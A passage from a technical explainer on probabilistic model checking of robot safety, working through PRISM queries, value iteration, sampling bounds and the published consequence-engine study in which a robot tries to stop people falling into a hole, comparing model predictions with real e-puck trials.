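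A coin flip in the model means that the robot chooses at random, so it is a poor way to represent the modeller's ignorance of how the program breaks ties. If the program takes the first action on its list, experiments should show harm in about 20% or 60% of runs, depending on which action comes first, and the model's figure of 40% will be wrong in either case.

Modellers can also introduce probabilities by accident. Ye and Woodcock explain that when several transitions are possible at once, an MDP leaves the choice between them open, but a Markov chain gives them equal probabilities. Changing the first word of the file from `mdp` to `dtmc` can therefore assign equal probabilities to every choice the modeller had left open.

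Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, show how to tell from an agent program whether an MDP is necessary. Their agents respond to events by carrying out plans, each with a condition that triggers it. If no two plans share a trigger, each event starts at most one plan, and a Markov chain is enough as long as the probabilities of all sensor readings and action results are known. If two plans share a trigger, the agent may have to choose between them, and the model becomes an MDP unless something else determines the choice.

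Izzo and colleagues use the example of a vessel that searches for mines. When it discovers that it has missed some spots, it can go back at once or wait until the end of the mission. With that choice left open, the lowest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps was 0.6357. In a second version of the program, without the choice, the probability was 0.6389. This small difference does not show that the choice is unimportant, because the two versions also differ in other conditions and the paper does not report the highest probability for the open version. Leaving the choice open added little to the computing time. The open version, an MDP, had about 70% more states than the Markov chain used for the second version, but each model took 38 seconds to build and about 2 seconds to check.

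## Computing the probability of harm

PRISM can compute many properties of a finished model, but "how likely is harm?" is too vague a question. It leaves open whether a fall after an hour counts, and which policy the robot follows if the model doesn't fix its choices. Questions for PRISM are therefore written in a formal notation that settles such points. Much of that notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language from the 1990s for stating how likely events are over time.

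### An illustrative scenario

In this invented example, a person is two squares from a hole. At each step she moves one square closer with probability q and otherwise waits. The robot needs two steps to reach her, and she is safe once it arrives. If she falls on the second step, the robot is too late to prevent the harm.

The robot's trigger is the condition under which it starts to treat her as in danger and acts. With an early trigger, it sets off at the start. With a late trigger, it sets off when she is one square from the hole. A third robot never intervenes. In PRISM, one file covers all three:

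```
dtmc
const double q = 0.5;
const int trigger;      // 2 = early, 1 = late, 0 = never
module scene
  d : [0..2] init 2;    // her distance from the hole
  t : [0..2] init 2;    // steps the robot still needs
  over : bool init false;
  [] d>0 & t>0 & d<=trigger -> q:(d'=d-1)&(t'=t-1) + 1-q:(t'=t-1);
  [] d>0 & t>0 & d>trigger  -> q:(d'=d-1) + 1-q:true;
  [] (d=0 | t=0) & !over    -> (over'=true);
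  [] over                   -> true;
endmodule
label "fall" = d=0;
rewards "severity"
  d=0 & !over : 10;
  d>0 & t=0 & !over : 4;
endrewards
```

The first command applies once the robot has set off, so the robot gets one step nearer whether or not the person moves. The second applies before that, when only the person can move. The last two end the run. The block at the bottom assigns a severity of 10 to a fall and 4 to an interception, on the assumption that the robot always bumps into the person when it stops her.

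### Asking the question in PRISM

These are the main queries about harm:

| PRISM query | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "fall" ]` | How likely is she ever to fall? |
| `P=? [ F<=4 "fall" ]` | How likely is she to fall within four steps? |
| `P<=0.3 [ F "fall" ]` | Is the probability that she ever falls at most 0.3? |
| `R{"severity"}=? [ C ]` | What is the average total severity of a run? |
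| `Pmin=? [ F "fall" ]` | What is the lowest probability of a fall under any policy? |
| `Pmax=? [ F "fall" ]` | What is the highest probability of a fall under any policy? |

The third query returns yes or no, which suits checking against a fixed safety limit. The last two are for MDPs, where the probability depends on the policy.

Most questions about harm can be written with `F` ("eventually"). For instance, Dennis and colleagues ask for the probability that a robot handing a table leg to a person eventually drops it. `G` ("always") can express the opposite, that harm never occurs, so the value of `P=? [ G !"fall" ]` is one minus that of the first query in the table. `U` ("until") adds a condition that must hold until the event occurs. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use it to ask for the highest probability that a robot reaches its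 goal without first entering a hazardous square.

PRISM can also combine queries using ordinary arithmetic. For example, PRISM's *The P operator* divides the probability that one component fails by the probability that any component fails. Similarly, dividing the probability of a harmful fall by the probability of any harm would show what share of harmful runs involve a fall rather than a collision.

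The earlier question about whether the aircraft eventually follows every threat of collision with an evasive manoeuvre needs an `F` inside a `G`. PCTL does not allow this, but PRISM's wider language does. Answering it takes more work, because the model checker has to turn the formula into a small state machine that tracks the formula's progress, then combine that machine with the model.

### The equations for a Markov chain

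To answer the first query, the model checker gives each state s a value x(s), the probability that a run from s ever reaches harm. The values follow these rules:

- If s is a harm state, x(s) = 1.
- If no path from s leads to harm, x(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), where P(s, s′) is the probability of a step from s to s′ and the sum covers every possible next state.

The last rule averages the next states' values, weighting each by the probability of moving to that state. A run that has not yet reached harm must take at least one more step to get there. It moves to s′ with probability P(s, s′), and its probability of harm from there is x(s′), regardless of how it arrived.

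The rule for 0 is needed because the equations can have many solutions without it. For example, after the robot has blocked the person, the model stays in the same state forever. The averaging rule would give only x = x for that state, which is true of any number. The model checker therefore finds the states with no path to harm and sets them to 0 before it does any arithmetic.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Write x(d, t) for the probability of a fall when the person is d squares from the hole and the robot still needs t steps. With the early trigger:

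x(1, 1) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q

x(2, 1) = 0

x(2, 2) = q · x(1, 1) + (1 − q) · x(2, 1) = q²

The value of x(2, 1) is 0 because the robot arrives on the next step and she can't cover two squares by then. She falls only if she moves on both of the first two steps.

With the late trigger, she is already one square away when the robot sets off:

x(1, 2) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · x(1, 1) = q + (1 − q)q = 1 − (1 − q)²

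Before that, she may wait at the starting square for any number of steps. As long as q is above 0, she eventually moves, so the probability of harm from the start is also 1 − (1 − q)². She is saved only if she waits on both of the steps the robot needs.

If the robot never intervenes, the probability x that a person one square from the hole eventually falls in satisfies x = q + (1 − q)x, so x = 1. The probability is also 1 from two squares away.

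At q = 0.5, the probability of a fall is therefore 0.25 with the early trigger, 0.75 with the late one and 1 with no intervention. If two robots had the same ranked rules and differed only in these triggers, the one with the late trigger would let three times as many people fall. A real person's q would have to come from data.

### Time limits and severity

A query with a step limit uses the same averaging rule, but counts down the steps. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in a harm state and 0 everywhere else. With k steps left, a state that is not yet harmful gets the weighted average of its successors' values for k − 1 steps. At q = 0.5, the probabilities of a fall are:

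| Robot | Within 2 steps | Within 3 | Within 4 | Within 10 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Late trigger | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.748 | 0.75 |
| No intervention | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.989 | 1 |

With a limit of two steps, all three robots look equally good. With a limit of three, the late trigger still looks no better than doing nothing, because the earliest it can lead to a rescue is the end of the third step. A time limit should be long enough for an intervention to make a difference.

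Expected severity is the average severity over all runs, weighted by probability. With the early trigger it is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. The late trigger gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, and no intervention gives 10. Every run ends in either a fall or a collision, so if a collision also counts as harm, the probability of harm is 1 for all three robots. Their expected severity still differs, but the size of the difference depends on the scores of 10 for a fall and 4 for a collision.

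Expected severity is easy to get wrong in PRISM. It uses "reward" for any quantity that adds up along a run, even a harmful one, and it adds a state's reward at every step the run spends there. The variable `over` in the example makes a fall count only once. Without it, the run would stay in the fall state and add 10 at every step, so the total would be infinite.

The query `R{"severity"}=? [ F "fall" ]`, which computes the expected severity accumulated until she falls, also fails. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, this kind of query leaves out the reward of the state where it stops, so it would omit the severity of the fall itself. It also returns infinity if the run has any chance of never reaching that state, so a robot that saved most people would get an infinite expected severity.

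### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Algebra is too slow for large models. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that PRISM and Storm both use value iteration by default for MDPs. On a Markov chain, where the method is easier to follow, it starts by assigning 1 to the harm states and 0 to all others. In each round, it replaces the value of every undecided state with the weighted average of its successors' current values.

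After k rounds of value iteration, each state's value is the probability of harm within k steps. In the late-trigger row of the table, the value is 0.25 after two rounds, 0.5 after three, and 0.625 after four. From the third round on, each round halves the distance to the true probability of 0.75.

PRISM normally stops the calculation when the largest change between two successive rounds falls below a threshold, by default 10⁻⁶. The values can still be far from the correct answer at that point if they are rising very slowly.

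Suppose a person is standing at the edge of the hole. At each step she falls in with a probability of one in ten million, walks away for good with the same probability, and otherwise stays where she is. Falling and walking away are equally likely, so the probability that she ever falls is 0.5. After one round, value iteration gives 10⁻⁷. If the rule is to stop when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶, the calculation ends there and greatly underestimates the danger.

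Real tools have made errors of this kind. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports tests on an MDP with only 41 states, where the correct answer was 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. The example was built to expose the problem, but *Sound Value Iteration* says that practical benchmarks are affected too.

A loose threshold can also distort an ordinary result. In the Storm tutorial, Volk and colleagues calculate the highest probability of winning a children's board game. They get about 0.63 with the default precision of 10⁻⁶, but 0.58 with a precision of 0.1. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early when calculating the probability of harm makes the robot look safer than it is.

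Several methods put a limit on the error:

- Interval iteration runs a second calculation from above, starting at 1 for every state that might lead to harm. The true answer lies between the two, and the calculation stops only when they are close together. For the person at the edge, the bounds after one round are 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, so it has to continue.
- Sound value iteration also calculates the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. If 30% of runs have reached harm and 5% are undecided, the probability of harm is between 0.30 and 0.35.
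- Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary method first, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and checks whether the guess is valid. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), difficult models may need many guesses, which can make it slower than the other two.

The first two methods need some preparation for MDPs, because a policy may be able to loop forever and keep the upper bound from coming down. Bounding the error also doesn't speed up models that converge slowly. For the person at the edge, interval iteration would need about 69 million rounds to bring its two bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other, whereas solving her single equation gives 0.5 immediately.

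### The lowest and highest probability

In an MDP, each action has its own weighted average. To find the lowest probability of harm, the model checker takes the smallest of these averages in each state:

x(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

To find the highest probability of harm, the model checker takes the largest value among the actions available in each state. The rule for assigning 0 also changes, so that for the lowest probability, a state gets 0 if at least one policy is certain to avoid harm from there.

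Suppose the modeller leaves the trigger open, so that the robot can set off or wait at each step. When the person is two squares away and q = 0.5, setting off gives a probability of harm of 0.25. If the robot waits for one step and then does the best it can, the probability is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. The lowest probability is therefore 0.25, which the robot achieves with the policy of setting off at once. The highest is 1, which results if the robot never sets off.

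The designer can compare a robot with this range. On its own, a 0.75 probability of a fall could reflect a dangerous scene or a poor robot, but the minimum of 0.25 shows that two thirds of those falls were avoidable.

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues made a similar comparison for a drone that searches for objects. Its existing controller sent it back to recharge when the battery fell below a threshold that, like the robot's trigger, somebody had chosen. They used PRISM to find the quickest policy, which was to recharge when the drone was already close to its base. In one layout, this cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975.

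A yes-or-no query on an MDP is true only if it holds under every policy. For example, `P<=0.3 [ F "fall" ]` requires every policy to keep the probability of a fall at or below 0.3. With the trigger left open, the query is false, even though the early trigger would meet the limit.

The lowest probability can also be too optimistic, because by default a policy may use everything in the model's state, including facts the robot cannot detect. Giaquinta and colleagues had this problem with the drone. If the model fixed the objects' positions, the best policy was to fly straight to them. They solved the problem by giving each unexplored square a probability of containing an object. Similarly, if a model fixes a person's route in advance, the best policy will be for the robot to meet her on it.

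In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy can use only what the robot can observe. Volk and colleagues analyse a version of their board game in which somebody secretly removes fruit before play begins. The best probability of winning is about 0.666 if the policy can use the hidden state and 0.660 if it can't. The difference is small in this game, but the calculation for a POMDP takes much longer, and no algorithm can solve every such problem exactly.

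If the model also leaves the person's choices open, neither `Pmin` nor `Pmax` shows how well the robot can do against the person's worst behaviour. Computing this requires a stochastic game, which keeps the robot's choices separate from the person's. PRISM has an extension for such games, but Giaquinta and colleagues found that it could not handle models as large as theirs.

### How large a model can be

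With either trigger, the two-square example has nine states. For the drone with two objects to find, a 4 by 4 grid gave 860,689 states and took under 3 seconds to check. A 6 by 4 grid, which required a larger battery, gave about 150 million states and took 514.5 seconds. This 50% increase in squares multiplied the number of states by about 174, mainly because each state has to record which squares the drone has already searched.

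Some much larger models are manageable. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as mature general-purpose tools, and mentions Bluetooth models with more than 10¹⁰ states. The tools can handle models this large by storing repeated patterns once instead of listing every state. PRISM's *Computation engines* says that its fully symbolic engine can handle extremely large models if they are structured and regular. The number of states alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a check will finish.

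Modellers can also split the problem into cases and check each one separately. In one version of the drone model, two objects could be in any of 378 combinations of squares. Giaquinta and colleagues checked a model of about 200,000 states for each combination and averaged the results. The same approach would work for a robot near a hole, given a list of possible starting positions.

Merging states that behave identically can also help. Volk and colleagues cut the number of states in their board game from about 22,500 by 95% without changing the answer. Some models are small enough for a working robot to use. The survey describes robots in offices and care homes that repeatedly ran probabilistic model checking as their maps changed.

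### Estimating by sampling

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of harm by running the model many times at random and calculating the fraction of runs that are harmful. If the person falls in 7,500 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.75.

Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. For n independent runs, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that probability below δ, the number of runs must satisfy:

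n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 18,445. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of states, but it quadruples when the error is halved.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against using this bound for probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701 runs.

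They also found that many tools report more confidence than their methods justify. A 95% confidence method should produce an interval that contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but common textbook formulas don't achieve this for some probabilities. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, only five used a method with a proven guarantee by default, and PRISM was not among them.

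Sampling is better when the model is too large to store or includes detailed physics that can't be reduced to a manageable list of states. It needs only a program that can produce random runs, and it uses very little memory. A robot's own simulator could be that program if its random events had realistic probabilities. According to the 2025 survey, sampling works particularly well for Markov chains with a time limit. Each run ends when it reaches the limit. Without a limit, it may be hard to tell whether a person who is still waiting will ever fall.

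Sampling does not suit MDPs well, because simulating a random run requires a probability for every choice, and an MDP does not assign probabilities to the choice of action. Picking actions at random would not usually give the lowest or highest probability of harm.

### Rare and severe harms

Suppose a fall happens once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 18,445 runs would then have an 83% chance of containing no falls. If it contained none, the estimate would be 0, which is well within the error bound of 0.01, but that bound is a thousand times larger than the probability being estimated. Even with a method suited to rare events, a sample with no falls would show with 95% confidence only that the probability was below about 1 in 6,200. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value would take roughly 38 million runs.

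Solving the equations doesn't depend on a rare run occurring, so it is usually better for rare harms if the model is small enough. It still needs enough precision, since an error of 10⁻⁶ would be a tenth of the answer here. According to the 2025 survey, very low probabilities can make this kind of analysis computationally demanding too.

Expected severity is even harder to estimate by sampling if rare outcomes are extremely severe. Budde and colleagues give an example in which one run in a thousand scores 1,000 and the rest score 0, so the average is 1. They took samples of 500 runs and calculated the usual 95% interval for each, but only about 39% of the intervals contained the true average. Most samples included no severe run, so their average was 0 and their interval had zero width.

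If the maximum score is known, Hoeffding's bound gives a reliable confidence interval for the average score. In the two-square example, every run scores between 0 and 10, so 18,445 runs are enough to put the average within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. If the designer raised the score for a fall to 1,000, the same number of runs would guarantee only that the average is within 10 of the true value, at the same confidence.

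## The published case of two people and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) combined these methods for the consequence engine and presented the result at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The work was done quickly. The Verifiable Autonomy project's public programming log, *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), starts with a change made on 24 September 2014. In November, the team announced on a University of Liverpool blog (2014) that the workshop had accepted the paper, and described the work as "only preliminary".

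### The grid

The scene is a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can't reach its goal in one move, presumably because the hole lies on the direct line, so it has to go to one side or the other first.

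For each possible destination, the robot's simulator lists the squares that the straight line to it touches. It predicts that the robot will fall in if one of those squares is the hole, and will collide with a person if one of them contains a person. It also predicts that anyone standing next to the hole will fall in.

That last rule determines when the robot can react. No square on the edge of the grid touches the central one, so nobody counts as in danger at the start, and each person has to move at least once before the robot can react to her.

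Dennis and colleagues do not explain how an interception cancels the predicted fall, but it must cancel it. Otherwise, with the 2014 scores, a rescue would score 14 for the collision plus the fall, compared with 10 for leaving the person alone, and the filter would avoid every rescue.

They used such a crude world because AJPF needs a finite number of states, whereas the laboratory robots could be anywhere in their arena.

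### What AJPF could and could not prove

AJPF checked every possible course of events in the model and confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that nobody falls, because people sometimes do. In several situations the hole is between the robot and a person about to step into it, so the robot has no safe path to her.

Dennis and colleagues therefore proved something narrower. They changed the simulated world so that it told the robot when a person was in danger and when there was a safe path to her. This information had no effect on what the robot did, but it gave AJPF something to check. For person 1, the property was:

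□( B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1)) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)) )

In words, if the robot r ever believes that person 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never believes from then on that she is in the hole. They proved the same for person 2. (The paper prints the brackets so that the first □ covers only the part before the arrow. Read literally, that makes the property trivially true, since nobody is in danger at the start. Dennis words it differently again in her 2021 slides: if the robot can always find a safe path when it believes the person is in danger, she doesn't fall.)

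The property holds for both people, even though the robot might be expected to save one and leave the other at risk when both step up to the hole at the same moment. Dennis and colleagues found that whenever this happened, the hole lay between the robot and person 2. The robot had no safe path to her, so the property did not require it to save her, and it never had to choose between two people it could reach.

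### The probability of a fall

They then exported the model to PRISM. Person 1 never falls, and person 2 falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32), so both people escape with probability 0.28125 (9/32).

Person 2 therefore falls in most runs of the model, even though AJPF has proved the rescue property for her in that model. The two results are compatible because the proof covers only the moments when the robot has a safe path to her, while PRISM counts every fall.

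Dennis and colleagues trace the high figure to the robot's first move. Nobody is in danger yet, so the filter doesn't require a rescue, and the robot moves to the safe square nearest its goal. That square is always the same far corner, which puts the hole between the robot and person 2. If she then steps up to the hole, the robot can't help her.

The filter ranks humans as a group, so it does not favor person 1. Person 2 is worse off because a routine outside the filter picks the square nearest the goal. The paper notes that the outcome would have differed if the robot had picked at random among equally distant safe squares, but gives no figures for that version.

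The paper also doesn't break 23/32 down into the paths that lead to a fall, or say exactly which property PRISM checked and when a run ended. The ending matters because the robot's program stops once it reaches the goal, so person 2 may sometimes survive only because she hadn't moved far enough by then. In the earlier two-square example, a person whom nobody helps falls within four steps with probability 0.688, which is close to the grid's 23/32 (0.719). That example has a different layout and can't explain the grid's figure, but it shows why a baseline would be useful. Without a run of the same grid in which the robot ignores everyone, we can't tell how much the robot helped person 2, if at all. The code is available, so someone could still work this out.

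### The trials with real robots

The 2014 trials used e-puck robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The e-pucks that stood in for people could not detect the hole and drove straight at it.

The robot with the consequence engine always avoided the hole when it was on its own. When another e-puck was present as a stand-in, the robot diverted it every time. In a typical run, the engine predicted the fall 4 seconds after the start, the robot intercepted the stand-in at 5.6 seconds, and the danger was over by 9.4 seconds. Winfield and colleagues don't say how many of these runs they did, so it is hard to know how much weight a perfect record deserves. A robot that failed one time in four would still manage ten rescues in a row about 6% of the time.

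For the last trial they added a second stand-in and pointed both at the hole from the same distance. Winfield gives the exact counts for the 33 runs in a 2014 post on his blog. The robot rescued only one stand-in during 16 runs, both during 3 and neither during 14. It saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in about 9%.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 33 runs. The Wilson interval, a common method, gives 95% ranges of about 41 to 73% for saving at least one person and 3 to 24% for saving both. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives about 39 to 75% and 2 to 24%.

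In the 14 complete failures, the robot had time to save one of the two stand-ins. Videos showed that it sometimes set off towards one, then almost immediately turned towards the other, and lost too much time to reach either. In one run, the engine detected danger to both at 5.7 seconds. At 7.6 seconds the robot had still not settled on one of them, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed both. It then turned round and drove to its goal. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of an unfinished rescue, so the robot can abandon its first choice.

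Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people, arguing that it should come from ethics rather than engineering. That is reasonable for a rule about whom to save, but a rule to finish whichever rescue the robot has already started would not favour either person in advance, and it might have prevented many of these failures.

Nobody would have found the problem from the counts alone. The robot rescued 22 of the 66 stand-ins, or one in three. If each stand-in had an independent one-in-three chance of rescue, 33 runs would average about 15 with no rescue, 15 with one and 4 with two. The actual counts were 14, 16 and 3. A model built on that assumption would fit the results well but be wrong about why people were harmed.

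### Setting the two side by side

| Outcome | Grid model | E-puck trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both people fall | 0% | 42.4% (14 runs) |
| One person falls | 71.9% | 48.5% (16 runs) |
| Nobody falls | 28.1% | 9.1% (3 runs) |
| Average falls per run | 0.72 | 1.33 |

The grid looks safer than the real robot by every measure except the chance that exactly one person falls. That chance is lower for the real robot, but this doesn't show that it is safer, because many of its other runs ended with two falls.

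The small number of runs does not explain the gap. In the model, the two people can never both fall in the same run, but both fell 14 times in the trials. If the true chance of saving both were 28.125%, 33 runs would contain three or fewer such successes less than 1% of the time.

"Not fallen" also means slightly different things in the two rows. In the trials, the stand-ins drove steadily at the hole, so the robot had almost certainly diverted any that stayed out. In the model's grid, a person can stay out of the hole without being rescued, because she waited.

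### Why the figures differ

Dennis and colleagues describe the probabilities as "very different" from the experimental ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the crude environment, in which the robot can reach any square in a single step, and also mention the way the people move.

Free movement rules out the failure seen in the trials. The robot completes its rescue in one step, so the grid has no halfway state in which it could turn back, and changing the 50% to another number would not add one. Free movement also causes a different failure by letting the robot jump to the far corner before anybody is in danger, whereas an e-puck at top speed would cover about 5 centimetres before its engine ran again.

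The robots also get different amounts of warning. In the grid, the robot gets its warning when a person is one square from the hole. The e-puck's engine looked far enough ahead for a stand-in to travel more than the width of the hole. The real robot could therefore respond earlier, which it needed to do because it was much slower relative to the scene.

People in the grid move at random, so one may reach the edge of the hole while the other is still waiting, and the robot can deal with them one after the other. The experimenters wanted a balanced dilemma in the trials, so the stand-ins set off at about the same time, from the same distance and at the same speed, and the robot usually faced both dangers almost at once. The 58% describes that situation and is not the engine's success rate with pairs of people in general.

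In the trials, chance came from small differences in the robots' starting positions and times. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to this noise. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one stand-in slightly before the other, and the robot had already committed to a rescue when the engine detected the second danger. Their explanation implies that a perfectly symmetrical trial would never end in a rescue. The grid leaves out this noise, and its robot and people always start in the same squares.

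Finally, the two programs choose actions differently. Dennis and Fisher describe the 2015 work as converting an evaluation based on numerical measures into logical reasoning about outcomes. Unlike the grid's filter, one of the e-puck program's weighted scores favoured moving towards anybody in danger. With two people in danger, that score favoured two directions, and a small change in position could change which one had the better total.

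The scoring probably matters less than the movement. The 2014 weights already put humans before robots, so both programs would attempt a rescue when only one person was in danger. The scoring is more likely to affect which of two people the robot heads for, and whether it keeps going.

Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A first test could limit the grid robot to one square per step and recalculate the probabilities. The trials give no reason to doubt PRISM's calculations for the grid, but they show that the grid was a poor guide to how often and in what ways the real robot would fail.

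### The authors' second look

In 2019, Bremner and the same three authors listed the mismatch in probabilities among several discrepancies found during the verification. They concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical decision-making from Python code that is tightly embedded in a larger Python program.

Their answer was the Python library and automatic translator behind the NAO proofs. To make the translation reliable, they restricted what a programmer may write. The part of a rule that specifies the action must be a sequence of commands without loops or branches. The part that defines when the rule applies can combine beliefs using "and", "or" and "not", and compare options through a series of if-statements. Any other Python calculation, such as how close a task would bring the human to danger, counts as part of the surroundings, and AJPF tries every possible result.

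The translator removes the risk of mistakes in rewriting the program by hand, but it still produces a model of the Python code. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a tool that checks Python directly.

The new link does not deal with the main cause that the 2015 paper gave for the gap. A perfect translation of the robot's rules would still give the wrong probability if the robot in the model could cross the arena in one step. Letting AJPF try every result of a calculation is not enough either, because PRISM would need the probability of each one.

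The 2019 paper does not calculate a new probability of harm, so it cannot show whether the closer link would have improved the old estimate. Because it describes only one representative run of each experiment, it also gives no success rates to compare with a model.

A non-exhaustive search found no later probabilistic analysis of the same scenario. Dennis's 2021 slides still used the 2015 paper as the example of probabilistic model checking for ethical risk. Researchers have since applied related methods to other machines. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses PRISM to estimate the probability that a farm robot injures somebody while moving between rows. That probability falls as the person in the model becomes more aware, and more accurate sensors make the underlying hazard less likely.

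## Where the input probabilities come from and how much they matter

PRISM accepts any set of probabilities that add up to 1, whether somebody measured them or made them up. If the people in the grid moved towards the hole with probability 0.2 or 0.9 instead of 0.5, PRISM would return an equally precise answer, but for people who behave differently. Anyone who relies on a probability of harm therefore needs to know where the inputs came from and how much errors in them would change the answer.

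### Sources of a probability

The easiest way to get an input probability is to assume one. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, modelled a robot that hands a table leg to a person. They had no measurements or specifications for its sensors, so they assumed that each was right 95% of the time. With assumed probabilities, the model can show how often handovers would succeed if the sensors were that accurate, but not how often they actually succeed.

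Expert judgement is better if the expert has seen similar machines fail. But few experts can honestly give an exact probability. A range, or a statement such as "I'm 90% sure the failure rate is below one in a thousand", is easier to defend.

Simulation suits quantities that depend mainly on physics. Giaquinta and colleagues used small-scale simulations of their drone to estimate how long each action takes. But simulators can get the physics badly wrong. In the first simulations of the table-leg robot, grip failures spoiled about 20% of handovers, but when Webster and colleagues had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, its grip failed three times.

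Laboratory trials measure the real machine, but only with the people and conditions in the laboratory. Eight of the ten volunteers in the handover trials worked or studied in robotics. Each volunteer practised until three handovers in a row had succeeded, and was told to try to make every test succeed. The results therefore support claims about trained, willing users, but are weak evidence of how handovers would go with a distracted visitor.

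Field data come from the setting where the robot is used, but they rarely contain enough serious accidents to estimate how likely they are. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, add that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete.

Probabilities of human behaviour are usually the least reliable inputs. Behaviour varies with who is present, what they know and how tired they are, and nobody can ethically measure it by letting people walk towards a real hole. People also react to the robot, so a rate measured without a robot may not apply once one starts moving towards them. Webster and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the probability that the person loses interest to zero. That is reasonable for a study of the robot's reliability, but a model of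 harm that did the same would leave out many accidents.

### Changing one number in the two-square example

In the two-square example, q is the probability that the person moves closer to the hole at each step. Suppose an observer watches for 20 steps and sees 10 moves. The best estimate of q is 0.5, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. The probability of a fall is q² with the early trigger and 1 − (1 − q)² with the late one:

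| q | Early trigger | Late trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only twenty observations, the fall rates under both triggers are very uncertain. The early trigger could let anywhere from 9% to 49% of people fall. But the late trigger's rate is higher throughout the range, by 2q(1 − q), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1. A designer who only has to choose between the two triggers therefore doesn't need a better estimate.

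A designer who has to meet a fixed limit may need an estimate of q. If the probability of a fall must not exceed 0.3, the early trigger meets the limit only when q is at most about 0.55. Uncertainty about q also makes the size of the early trigger's advantage uncertain. At q = 0.3, 5.7 times as many people fall with the late trigger as with the early one, but at q = 0.7 only 1.9 times as many do.

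At q = 1 the advantage disappears, because a person who walks steadily reaches the hole in two steps, and the robot needs two steps to reach her even if it sets off at once. Steady walkers are plausible, since the e-pucks that stood in for people drove straight at the hole.

The model can give the wrong answer even when q is accurate. Suppose half of all people walk steadily towards the hole and the other half stand still. An observer who watched a few steps of each person would again see movement about half the time. But every walker falls and nobody else does, so the probability of a fall is 0.5 with either trigger. The model gives 0.25 and 0.75 because it makes each step independent of the last, whereas these people have already decided what to do.

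### Formulas and intervals

Changing one or two inputs by hand works, but ten inputs with ten values each would give ten billion combinations to try.

Parametric model checking leaves selected probabilities as symbols and returns a formula instead of a number. For the early trigger, it would return q². For larger Markov chains, the formula is a ratio of two polynomials. Zhao and colleagues have a computer derive the formula before the robot sets out, so during the mission the robot only has to substitute the latest values.

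In the formula, the probability of a fall under both triggers rises with q, so the two ends of the range for q give the lowest and highest probabilities. They don't give the lowest and highest difference between the triggers, which is 0.42 at both ends but 0.5 in the middle.

An interval model gives each uncertain transition a lowest and a highest probability. The model checker computes the smallest and largest results that any permitted values can produce. With q between 0.3 and 0.7, the results range from 0.09 to 0.49 for the early trigger and from 0.51 to 0.91 for the late one, the same as the formulas give.

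The two methods can disagree when one unknown appears in several places. Suppose harm occurs only if a person steps into a robot's path and then waits there for a step. If she moves with probability q at each step, the probability of harm is q(1 − q), which stays between 0.21 and 0.25 as q goes from 0.3 to 0.7. A basic interval model lets q differ between steps, for example 0.7 and then 0.3, so it gives a range of 0.09 to 0.49. That range is correct if her behaviour can change between steps. If q is unknown but fixed, the range is still a safe bound but is much too wide.

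### Learning probabilities from missions

Zhao and colleagues combine expert opinion with data from a working robot. For ordinary events, they start from an initial estimate p₀ and a weight n₀, which states how many observations that opinion is worth. If the event then occurs k times in n opportunities, the new estimate is:

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Experts can rarely justify exact values for p₀ and n₀, so the method accepts a range for each and returns a range.

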